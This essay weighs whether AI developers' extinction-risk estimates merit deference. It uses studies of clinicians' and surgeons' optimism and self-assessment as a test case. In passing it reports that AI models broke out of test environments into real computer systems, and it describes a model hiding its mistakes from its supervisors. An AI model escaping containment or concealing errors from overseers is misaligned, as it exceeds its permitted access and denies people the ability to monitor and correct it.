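# Should AI developers' own risk estimates get deference? The evidence from practitioner optimism in medicine

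## What AI developers say about the risk, and what deferring to them would mean

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models. Some people at these companies think later systems could pose an existential risk, meaning that they could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Governments and the public have to decide how much to trust developers' estimates of this risk. They can rarely examine the systems as closely as the developers can, but the developers have a financial and professional stake in them.

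Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. Doctors know far more than their patients about an operation or a drug, but they also have a stake in it. Researchers have often compared doctors' beliefs with what then happened, and the results are relevant to how far to trust any practitioner, meaning someone who delivers or builds something whose benefits and harms are being judged.

### The statements of September 2026

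On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, and a self-improving system would do the research that leads to its successors. Coxon added that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

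The public was already uneasy when the posts appeared. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that same night, saying Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors), added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could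 kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed all three posts.

Coxon was a junior source. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had spent four months at Anthropic and had left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, critics say he stayed only six weeks. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about where the pressure to race would lead.

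More senior people then backed him. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Zeteo collected supporting posts from technical staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, so his warning was a change of mind and probably carries more information than a repeated warning would. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak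 freely about AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of extinction.

Another figure often appears beside Hubinger's but came from a different setting, a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that had gathered testimony from current and former lab employees. In the video, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The Reuters account, published by The Jerusalem Post on 29 September as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, included no time frame for his estimate.

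The best-known official rejection came from Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer. He told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about lost jobs and the end of humanity, and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could limit the harms. He gave no probability of his own. He was also hardly neutral. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) noted that he had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, a dispute that had since gone to court.

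People who build AI also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now building a company called AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but he takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. Lambert also thinks that a substantial group of employees at the frontier companies, though perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views. Coxon contrasted his two employers, writing in a post that TechSpot quoted that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

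Coxon and Marks were describing what their colleagues believe, but nobody in this exchange took a poll, and "could kill us all" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%. Hubinger and Nanda gave numbers, but only as lower bounds. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter, which Lichtenberg counts among the precedents. It asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing it shows support for that policy, but people with very different levels of worry could support it.

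### Personal probabilities, public statements and formal assessments

News reports tend to describe all of this as "what AI companies say about the risk". That phrase covers at least three different things, and evidence about how reliable one of them is may be of little use in judging the others.

Hubinger's figure is an employee's personal probability, posted without a method or a range, and it covers everything that any company or government might do with AI over ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, whereas outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An airline's accident rate, unlike Hubinger's figure, comes from counting flights. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential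 risk vibes* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold complained that a title such as "alignment science lead" makes 10% sound like an expert measurement when no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. That is a fair warning about how people hear the number, but it doesn't follow that Hubinger should have kept it to himself, since "a serious risk" would have been even less informative.

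An executive's public statement has more audiences, including customers, investors and regulators. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That category is wider than extinction, so his 25% does not conflict with Hubinger's 10%, and nobody can tell from the two figures which man is more worried. After Coxon's resignation, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but according to paddo, the company's official statement to CBS said its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. Coxon thinks executives understate their fears to the press, while critics think they exaggerate them to raise valuations. An outsider would need to know which is true before adjusting an executive's estimate up or down.

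A company's formal assessment of a model is much narrower. Before a release, staff test the model for particular dangers, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, and compare the results with limits in the company's written policy. They publish their conclusions in a document usually called a system card or a risk report. The conclusion concerns one model with its present safeguards, and is often a category or a verdict rather than a percentage. Some of these judgments have visible consequences. In late September, OpenAI said that it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. A company can, without contradiction, judge today's model safe enough to sell while its own alignment lead puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, because most of that risk may come from systems that do not exist yet, some of them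 built by other companies.

Legal disclosures are hard to compare with these statements. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to caution investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so Anthropic could include this warning while claiming very little about how likely the outcome is.

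### Deference and persuasion

Deference means moving one's estimate towards another person's because of who that person is, further than their stated reasons support. It is easy to confuse with persuasion, and the two usually happen together.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 2%, and a safety researcher at an AI company puts it at 12%. In a post, the researcher describes an experiment in which a model hid its mistakes from the people supervising it. The reader studies the experiment, finds it worrying and moves to 4%. This is persuasion, because an unsigned note describing the same experiment would have had the same effect. The reader then defers to the researcher by moving a quarter of the remaining distance, from 4% to 6%, solely because they believe that someone who works with such models every day surely knows more than fits into a post.

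In symbols, if *r* is the reader's estimate after weighing the reasons, *e* is the expert's estimate and *w* is the weight that the reader gives to the expert's standing, then

final estimate = *r* + *w* × (*e* − *r*),

which here gives 4 + 0.25 × (12 − 4) = 6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the expert's standing altogether, and a weight of 1 means adopting the expert's number. Real people do not reason this neatly, but the formula separates two decisions that are easy to run together: how large *w* should be, and whether *e* needs correcting before it goes in. It also makes plain that deference has no built-in direction. A reader who began at 30% would move down towards the same researcher.

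In the thread, Coxon called almost exclusively for deference. Fortune (2026) quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, objecting that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company's practices, and Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, objected similarly. If they are right, readers who raised their risk estimates after reading the thread were mostly responding to the fear of people in a position to know. VandeHei and Allen defended that response. They conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does.

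Insiders, meaning current or recent employees of companies that develop frontier models, have some information that outsiders, including academic AI researchers, lack. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public gets them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. This advantage is real but short, because outsiders can test a model themselves once it is released. Whatever part of an insider's authority rested on having seen the model first should then fade. Other private knowledge lasts longer, such as what happened in an incident the company never disclosed, or how colleagues behave when a deadline conflicts with a safety check.

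Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree have been listening to each other. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief grows more plausible to people because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence behind it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience, more than 150 million views within days, is not evidence either way. Ten colleagues who post agreement under a famous thread provide weaker evidence than ten who wrote down their estimates separately beforehand.

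People can also take others' worry seriously without adopting their numbers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he was less worried about extinction than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he did not know how worried he ought to be, that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought about the subject much less than about climate change. He treated their concern as a reason to study the question. Few people have time to do that, though, and a legislator who has to vote next month will end up deferring to somebody.

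### Why medicine is a useful test

A surgeon who recommends an operation resembles an AI developer in two ways that matter for deference. The surgeon understands the procedure far better than the patient does, including things that are hard to put into words, which is a reason for the patient to give the surgeon's estimate a large weight. The surgeon also has a stake in the procedure, through years of training, a reputation and often an income that depends on people agreeing to have it, which is a reason to suspect that the estimate is biased in favor of operating.

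In medicine, researchers can measure which way practitioners' estimates err, and by how much. Hospitals count deaths and complications, and trials compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. An investigator can ask a few hundred doctors what they expect and compare their answers with the results. Optimism here means expecting more benefit or less harm than someone later measures, and pessimism means the reverse. No such measurement exists for human extinction, so anyone who wants to know how practitioners' risk estimates go wrong has to start with practitioners whose estimates can be checked.

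Checking risk estimates takes simple arithmetic. Suppose a doctor gives each of five patients in fair health a 20% chance of dying within a year, and each of five sicker patients a 60% chance. A year later, one of the healthier five and three of the sicker five have died.

Estimates are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. One death in five is 20% and three in five is 60%, so this doctor is perfectly calibrated.

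Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Statisticians measure it with the c-statistic. Pairing each of the four patients who died with each of the six who lived gives 24 pairs. In 12 of them the doctor gave the higher probability to the patient who died, in 10 the two probabilities were equal, and in 2 the doctor gave the higher probability to the patient who lived. Counting ties as half gives a c-statistic of 17 out of 24, or 0.71. It is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell the patients apart, and 1 for someone who ranks every patient who died above every patient who lived.

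The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each patient, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival) and square it, then average over all the patients. Lower is better. A patient who survives after a 20% forecast adds 0.2², or 0.04, and a patient who dies after the same forecast adds 0.8², or 0.64. This doctor's ten squares add up to 2.0, for a score of 0.20. Three other forecasters could have seen the same ten patients:

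| Forecaster | Healthier five | Sicker five | Deaths expected | Deaths observed | c-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated doctor | 20% | 60% | 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Optimist who halves every figure | 10% | 30% | 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster who gives everyone the average | 40% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Forecaster who always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

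The optimist sorts patients as well as the calibrated doctor but scores no better than someone who says 50% every time. A patient who knew about the optimist's habit could double each figure and recover the calibrated doctor's forecasts. An expert with a steady bias of known size is therefore still worth listening to, because the listener can correct the expert's estimates before deferring to them. That correction isn't possible when nobody knows the size or direction of the bias.

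Ten patients would be too few to show such a habit. Even if the optimist's low figures were exactly right, four or more of the ten patients would die by chance about one time in nine. Studies of doctors' forecasts therefore need many patients, and preferably many doctors.

Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction can't usefully be checked against the outcome. It implies a 90% chance of survival, so humanity's survival to 2036 would barely count against it, and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction.

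### Which way to correct

If AI developers are as optimistic about what they deliver as medical practitioners tend to be, a developer who puts the risk at 10% is probably understating it, and an outsider should correct the number upwards before deferring to it. If developers halved their figures, as the imaginary optimist did, 10% would mean 20%.

But Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, and people who are already alarmed about AI may be more likely both to take such jobs and to speak up. If so, the public estimates come from the more worried developers and should be adjusted downward. Marks's remark about seniority also complicates the comparison with medicine. Senior staff usually have the most to lose from bad news about their product, so if practitioners simply understated the risks of their own work, senior staff should be the least worried. The medical evidence is also mixed, since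 clinicians often understate the harms of their treatments but surgeons tend to overstate the risk that a patient will die.

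## Surveys of what clinicians expect treatments to do

Tammy Hoffmann and Chris Del Mar, who study evidence-based practice at Bond University in Australia, collected all the surveys they could find that asked clinicians how much a treatment or test helps or harms patients. Their 2017 review, *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, is the broadest evidence on what clinicians expect from the care they provide.

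### The 2017 review of clinicians

Hoffmann and Del Mar searched four research databases up to March 2015, screened 8,166 records and kept 48 articles, with answers from 13,011 clinicians. They included only surveys that asked for a number, because an answer such as "quite effective" can't be checked against trial results. Twenty of the surveys covered treatments, 20 covered medical imaging and 8 covered screening. O'Reilly reports in *Clinicians often misestimate interventions' harms, benefits* that most of the surveys questioned only physicians, but nine also included other staff such as nurses.

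Far more of the surveys covered harms than benefits. Thirty covered only harms, 9 only benefits and 6 both, and the review's percentages for this split are based on these 45 surveys. The other three surveys probably covered neither, because the medical blog Science-Based Medicine reports that 8% of the review's 181 outcomes were neutral. An outcome here is a quantity that clinicians were asked to estimate, such as the chance that a bone scan causes a fatal cancer.

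Hoffmann and Del Mar used the figure treated as correct in each survey at the time, and counted how many clinicians had answered too low, correctly or too high. Some surveys reported only how many clinicians were right, so the counts of underestimates and overestimates cover fewer outcomes.

| | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes with a correct answer to compare | 28 | 69 |
| Most clinicians were right | 3 | 9 |
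| Outcomes with data on the direction of error | 22 | 58 |
| Most clinicians answered too high | 7 | 3 |
| Most clinicians answered too low | 2 | 20 |
| No majority erred in either direction | 13 | 35 |

According to *Clinicians May Have Inaccurate Views of Benefits, Harms of Treatments & Tests* (Brooks, 2017), the three benefits that at least half of clinicians got right were the effect of aspirin on strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the effect of statins on heart attacks and similar events, and the effect of mammograms on deaths from breast cancer.

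The table counts outcomes, not clinicians, so "20 of 58", or 34%, is not the share of clinicians who underestimate harms. In one survey, more than 90% of clinicians underestimated the risk of fatal cancer from a bone scan, which adds one to the 20. It would also have added one if 51% had underestimated the risk. If 45% had answered too low, 30% correctly and 25% too high, the outcome would have been counted in the bottom row, although nearly half the clinicians had understated the harm. The 34% also doesn't measure how far off the clinicians were.

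In the review, most participants overestimated the benefit on 7 of 22 outcomes and underestimated the harm on 20 of 58. Science-Based Medicine overstated these findings when it wrote that "most participants overestimated benefit and underestimated harm". The most common result was that no majority erred in either direction. Most clinicians will have been right on a few of those outcomes, but even allowing for these, there was no majority for an overestimate, an underestimate or the correct answer on at least 10 of the 22 benefit outcomes and 26 of the 58 harm outcomes.

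Where a majority of clinicians did err in one direction, the errors still lean towards optimism. The split on benefits was seven outcomes to two, which could easily be luck, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in nine tosses about one time in 11. The split on harms was 20 to three, and a coin gives 20 or more heads in 23 tosses only about once in 4,000 tries. The coin comparison is rough and overstates the evidence on harms, because a single survey can contribute several outcomes and doctors who underestimate the harm from one scan will tend to underestimate it for the next. Even so, the split on harms is hard to attribute to chance. The review is therefore stronger evidence that clinicians understate harms than that they overstate benefits.

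### Radiation doses

Imaging accounts for 20 of the 48 surveys, which usually ask about harm from radiation. The bone scan result appears to come from *Do physicians correctly estimate radiation risks from medical imaging?* (Finestone, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2003), which surveyed doctors at the annual meeting of the Israeli Orthopedic Society. The doctors chose from a set of figures for the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the scan. Fewer than 5% chose the correct figure, and the most popular choice, at 38.4%, was the one furthest from it.

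*Doctors' knowledge of radiation exposure* (Shiralkar, Rennie and colleagues, 2003), a British survey from the same year, gives a better idea of the size of such errors. The researchers interviewed 130 doctors individually at two hospitals. They asked each doctor to count a standard chest X-ray as one unit and estimate how many units a patient receives from other common procedures. For most procedures, an answer within 20% of the true value counted as correct. An arteriogram of the leg, which shows the arteries on X-ray, delivers 400 units, but the average answer was 26. Of all the answers, 97% were too low. None of the doctors, who included ten consultant radiologists, knew the actual dose of a chest X-ray (0.02 millisieverts).

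*Doctors’ knowledge of radiation* reports that when researchers put the same questions to 112 doctors in 2010, the average score had risen only from 23.3% to 29.4%. Training doesn't seem to help much. In *Doctors’ knowledge of patient radiation exposure from diagnostic imaging*, Keijzers and Britton (2010) tested 96 emergency doctors in Queensland, and those with formal teaching on radiation risk scored 40%, the same as those without. Overall, 78% of the doctors underestimated the lifetime risk of fatal cancer from a CT scan of the abdomen. People who work with the machines every day also make this mistake. In *Radiation awareness among radiology residents, technologists, fellows and staff*, Ramanathan and Ryan (2014) had 92 responses from the imaging department of an Ottawa hospital, and between 50% and 75% of the respondents underestimated the cancer risk.

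One possible reason is that nobody sees this harm happen. A cancer caused by a scan may appear many years later, and no test can distinguish it from a cancer with another cause. A doctor could therefore order scans for a whole career without learning that one had killed a patient.

Yet the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a study in which physicians who care for pregnant women overestimated the risk that an abdominal X-ray or CT scan in early pregnancy would cause malformations in the fetus. How optimistic doctors look in a review will therefore depend partly on how many of its surveys ask about cancer from scans and how many ask about birth defects.

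### Are clinicians less optimistic than their patients?

*Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2015), published two years before the clinician review, used much the same method to review surveys of patients and the public. It covered 35 studies with 27,323 participants. For 22 of the 34 benefit outcomes with usable data (65%), most participants overestimated the benefit, and for 10 of the 15 harm outcomes (67%), most underestimated the harm. At least half of participants estimated correctly for only two benefit outcomes and two harm outcomes.

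The corresponding figures for clinicians are 32% and 34%, but the two reviews can't support the conclusion that clinicians are half as optimistic as laypeople.

The patient and clinician surveys cover different questions. Of the 35 patient studies, 17 concerned screening and 22 covered only benefits. The clinician surveys were more often about imaging and harms. Nobody knows how well either group would have answered the other's questions, such as the one put to doctors about the radiation dose of a leg arteriogram.

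Counting majorities also exaggerates small differences. Suppose 55% of patients and 45% of doctors overestimate each of ten treatments. A count of majorities would then show patients as overoptimistic about all ten treatments and doctors about none, although the two groups differ by only ten percentage points. The result also depends heavily on what is counted. *Naively Optimistic?* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2014), a conference abstract of an early version of the patient review, counted whole studies instead of outcomes, and reported that patients overestimated the benefit in all 25 of the studies that had a correct answer to compare.

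A fair test would ask both groups the same question. In 2015, researchers asked 101 emergency patients, 570 emergency clinicians and 161 radiologists how the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis compares with that from a chest X-ray. Diagnostic Imaging reports that fewer than half of each group chose the right range. On birth defects, patients and doctors err in the same direction. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory also describes a Canadian survey of pregnant women who had been told that about 3% of babies have major malformations. The women estimated the risk after a scan or X-ray at 25.5% if they had undergone one and 15.7% if they had not.

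Patients also get many of their expectations from doctors. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2014), in *Our naive optimism about medical care*, suggest that patients expect too much partly because clinicians want to give them hope, and that clinicians then provide the treatments patients ask for. If so, comparing the two groups would give doctors too much credit for being less optimistic, because they caused some of the patients' optimism.

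Clinicians are probably somewhat less optimistic than their patients, since the gap between the reviews is wide and appears for both benefits and harms. But a patient who wants a numerical estimate of a treatment's benefits or harms would do better to find a published summary of the trials than to ask either group.

### Larger surveys since the review

Two later surveys covered ordinary drugs, which most of the radiation studies leave out, and help explain where the errors come from.

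*GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* (Treadwell, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of British general practitioners, based on the answers of 443 of them. The survey described fictional patients with common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, each with a treatment that guidelines recommend. The GPs estimated how many such patients in every 100 would avoid a bad outcome, or suffer a side effect, because of the treatment. The true figures averaged 2.9 in 100, and the GPs' answers were off by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Only 10.9% of the answers came within one percentage point of the true figure and 23.3% came within three, so the share counted as correct depends heavily on the margin researchers allow.

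The GPs' answers were too high 87.7% of the time, for harms as much as for benefits. Treadwell and colleagues note that this differs from what Hoffmann and Del Mar found, and suggest that GPs may exaggerate harms because they see the same patients for years and hear about their side effects. That's a reasonable guess, but it can't explain why GPs also overestimate benefits, because they can't see the strokes that a drug prevented.

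About 65% of the GPs reported low or very low confidence in their answers, and only 5% said they were quite or very confident. The more confident GPs were slightly more accurate, but confidence accounted for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy, so asking a doctor how sure they were would have helped a patient a little.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed primary care clinicians in the United States for *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*. Of the 723 clinicians they approached, 81% returned the survey, an unusually high rate, and 542 answered enough of it to be included. The clinicians read about four patients and estimated, for each, the chance of a bad outcome without treatment and the chance that treatment would prevent it.

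To interpret the survey results, readers need to distinguish relative from absolute risk reduction. If 4 in 100 untreated people have a stroke and 2 in 100 treated people do, the treatment has halved the risk, a relative reduction of 50%. But it has spared only 2 people in 100 a stroke, an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points. The absolute reduction equals the risk without treatment multiplied by the relative reduction, and patients need it to decide whether to be treated.

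| Treatment and outcome | Risk untreated: median answer | Risk untreated: evidence | Chance of benefit: median answer | Absolute reduction: evidence | Relative reduction: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin for atrial fibrillation, stroke within 1 year | 5% | 0.4–2% | 50% | 0.2–1% | 39–50% |
| Drugs for mildly high blood pressure, heart attack or similar within 5 years | 10% | 3–12% | 30% | 0–3.3% | 0–28% |
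| Bisphosphonates for osteoporosis, hip fracture within 5 years | 10% | 0.3–1% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% | 20–40% |
| Statins for mildly high cholesterol, heart attack or similar within 5 years | 10% | 2–5% | 20% | 0.3–2% | 19–33% |

The clinicians' answers look far too optimistic when compared with the absolute reductions. In each scenario, between 60% and 70% of them gave an impossible answer, because the benefit they estimated was larger than the patients' risk without treatment. A drug can't prevent a stroke in 50% of patients when only 5% would have had one. But when the same answers are compared with the relative reductions, the medians fall inside the range or just above it. Many of these clinicians had apparently learned the relative reduction, which journals and drug companies often quote, and gave it when they were asked for the absolute reduction.

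That does not explain everything, because between 38% and 54% of the answers, depending on the scenario, were higher than the largest relative reduction in the evidence. Simple arithmetic was not the main difficulty either. When Morgan and colleagues asked the clinicians to do just the calculation, with a risk of 3% and a relative reduction of 33%, the median answer was that treatment would help 2 patients in 100, close to the correct 1.

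These mistakes could affect patients even if the doctors felt no enthusiasm for the drugs. In the stroke scenario, clinicians who put the benefit near its true value of about 1% said they recommended treatment to roughly 35% of similar patients, while those who gave the median answer of 50% said they recommended it to about 60%.

The same clinicians also overestimated how often patients would do badly without treatment, especially in the osteoporosis scenario, where they put the risk of a hip fracture at ten or more times its real level. Overestimating this risk makes a treatment look more beneficial, even to a doctor who has the relative reduction right. A doctor who assumes a 10% risk of fracture will expect the drug to prevent a fracture in 2 to 4 patients in 100, when the true number is less than one.

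### Ignorance and optimism

Clinicians' answers can err mostly in one direction because of either a consistent bias or ignorance. A patient could correct for a consistent bias, but if ignorance is the cause, the direction will depend on the question.

A GP who has no idea how well a drug works might pick a number between 0 and 100 at random. If the true figure is 3, the guess will be too high about 97% of the time. Such guesses would make the GP seem optimistic about benefits and pessimistic about harms. The British GPs' answers fit this pattern rather well.

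Ignorance could also explain why doctors underestimated doses in the radiation surveys. Someone told that a chest X-ray counts as one unit will probably guess a number fairly close to one for other procedures, and nearly any such guess is too low for an arteriogram, which is worth 400 units. If ignorance is responsible, the same doctors should overestimate small doses and underestimate large ones. *Paediatric CT scan usage and referrals of children to computed tomography*, a German survey, found this pattern. In it, 67.8% of physicians overestimated a newborn's dose from an X-ray, and 66.1% underestimated a child's dose from a CT scan. The Queensland doctors who underestimated the cancer risk from CT also tended to overestimate the dose of a chest X-ray in millisieverts.

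To separate optimism from ignorance, researchers need questions that people can get wrong in either direction. A survey of 401 American gynecologists asked how screening women at average risk for ovarian cancer affects deaths from the disease. A large trial had already found that it does not reduce them, so the right answer was no effect. *US gynecologists’ estimates and beliefs regarding ovarian cancer screening’s effectiveness* reports that 40.4% answered correctly, 53.9% thought screening saved lives and only 5.7% thought it led to more deaths. This looks like real optimism, since most of the wrong answers favored screening. The survey also found that 57.6% of the gynecologists regularly recommended the screening to women at average risk.

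Another question in the same survey, about the share of positive screening results that are false alarms, is less informative. The correct figure is about 95%, and 78.3% of the gynecologists guessed too low, but there was hardly any room to guess too high.

If some of the optimism is real, it may come partly from experience. Hoffmann and Del Mar point to regression to the mean, the tendency of anything unusually bad to be closer to normal when measured again. People see a doctor about their back when the pain is at its worst. Many would feel better a few weeks later whatever the doctor did, but the doctor sees a patient who took a pill and improved. Clinicians' enthusiasm for their own specialty may add to their optimism.

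There is little evidence for this account's prediction that senior doctors, who have watched more patients recover, are more optimistic than junior ones. Senior orthopedists in the Israeli survey gave lower risk estimates for the bone scan than residents did. But Morgan and colleagues found no significant difference between trainees and practising clinicians, and Treadwell and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age or role, so seniority in these surveys is a poor guide to whose estimates to trust.

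### How good the "correct" answers were

These results depend on the surveys' answer keys, some of which were questionable. HospiMedica's *Emergency Doctors Poorly Educated on Radiation Risks* (2003), which reports a survey of American emergency doctors, treated 100 to 250 chest X-rays as the correct dose for an abdominal and pelvic CT scan. *Radiological informed consent in cardiovascular imaging*, apparently describing the same survey, puts the dose at about 500. An answer of 300 would be too high by the first key and too low by the second. Most of the doctors' errors were much larger than this discrepancy, so the overall result holds, but the number of doctors counted as exactly right might change.

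Answers about treatments can also go out of date, and the oldest survey in the clinician review is from 1981. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites a study of 363 papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had retested practices already in use. In 40% of them, the practice proved no better than what it had replaced, and another 22% were inconclusive. Researchers are more likely to retest a practice they doubt, so the failure rate for medicine as a whole is probably lower.

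Such mistakes would mostly hide optimism, because published research tends to exaggerate benefits. In Hoffmann and Del Mar's review, a doctor who believed an inflated figure from an early trial would count as correct, while one who doubted it would count as underestimating the benefit, even if a later trial showed that the doubt was justified.

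## How surgeons and physicians rate their own skill

The surveys of treatments asked doctors for figures they could have looked up, but doctors have to judge from experience how well they give an injection or read an X-ray. People who defer to practitioners often rely on that judgment too, because an estimate that an operation will go well, or that a new AI model is safe to release, depends partly on how likely practitioners think they are to avoid or catch their own mistakes.

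### Self-ratings and outside measures

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that checked doctors' ratings of themselves against an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated procedure or patients' records. The review screened 725 articles and kept 17 studies, which made 20 such comparisons. In seven comparisons, doctors who rated themselves higher also did better. In the other 13, the self-ratings had little or no relation to the outside measure, or doctors who rated themselves higher did worse.

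That count probably makes self-ratings look less useful than they are, because most of the studies were small, with 50 or fewer participants in nine of the 17. In one of the 13 unfavorable comparisons, 67 general practitioners in New Zealand rated their knowledge of subjects such as diabetes and took true-false tests on them, and the correlations between ratings and scores were about 0.2. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls steadily as the other rises.) A correlation of 0.2 could easily be due to chance among 67 doctors, but it would have been statistically significant by the usual test if there had been 100.

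One of the seven favorable comparisons, in which 55 Canadian doctors rated their sensitivity to patients' hidden emotions, is doubtful too. According to Davis and colleagues' own summary of the study, doctors who rated themselves more sensitive were significantly less accurate in their diagnoses. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) seem right to conclude from this review and an earlier one that physicians' self-ratings do predict their performance, but only weakly to moderately.

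The clearest inverse correlation between confidence and performance was −0.25, among 93 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who rated their confidence at injecting a knee and then injected an artificial one. After a training course, their ratings matched their performance better, but they were still overconfident.

Davis and colleagues noted that in several studies the least skilled and the most confident doctors were the least accurate at judging themselves. For example, among 311 residents (doctors in specialist training) in family medicine, those in the lowest quarter on an exam were poor at predicting their scores. The share of comparisons in which self-ratings matched outside assessments poorly did not appear to vary with the doctors' level of training or experience, and age and experience were unrelated to how accurately people judged their own knee injections.

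A correlation measures discrimination, meaning whether the doctors who rate themselves higher are better, but not whether doctors as a group rate themselves too highly. Some studies in the review suggest that they do. Fifty Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms used in medical research, and their explanations to an interviewer rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them. But many studies ask doctors only how confident they are, and Fraundorf and colleagues point out that an answer such as "somewhat confident" can't be too high or too low, because nobody has defined what score it predicts.

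Fraundorf and colleagues also suggest why physicians may stay overconfident. A patient who receives the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and the physician often never hears about the mistake. People are better at noticing that they don't know the answer to a particular question than at judging their overall skill. Fraundorf and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could skip test questions tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. So a doctor who misjudges how they compare with colleagues might still know which patient needs a second opinion. Someone deciding how far to trust an expert may learn more by asking which estimates the expert is least sure of than by asking how good the expert is.

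### Surgeons, experience and video

An expert can watch the same operation that a surgeon is rating. Nayar, Musto and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of this kind in *Self-Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2020), covering 1,753 participants and 68 procedures. When surgeons misjudged their performance, they tended to overestimate it. Older and more experienced surgeons rated themselves more accurately, as did surgeons who watched a video of their operation afterwards. Stressful conditions made self-ratings less accurate.

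The finding that experienced surgeons rate themselves more accurately may be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Suppose every surgeon gives themselves 4 out of 5, whatever their ability. A trainee whom experts rate at 2 will look badly overconfident. If that trainee becomes a senior surgeon whom experts rate at 4, the same self-rating will look perfectly accurate, although the surgeon has gained no insight into their own work.

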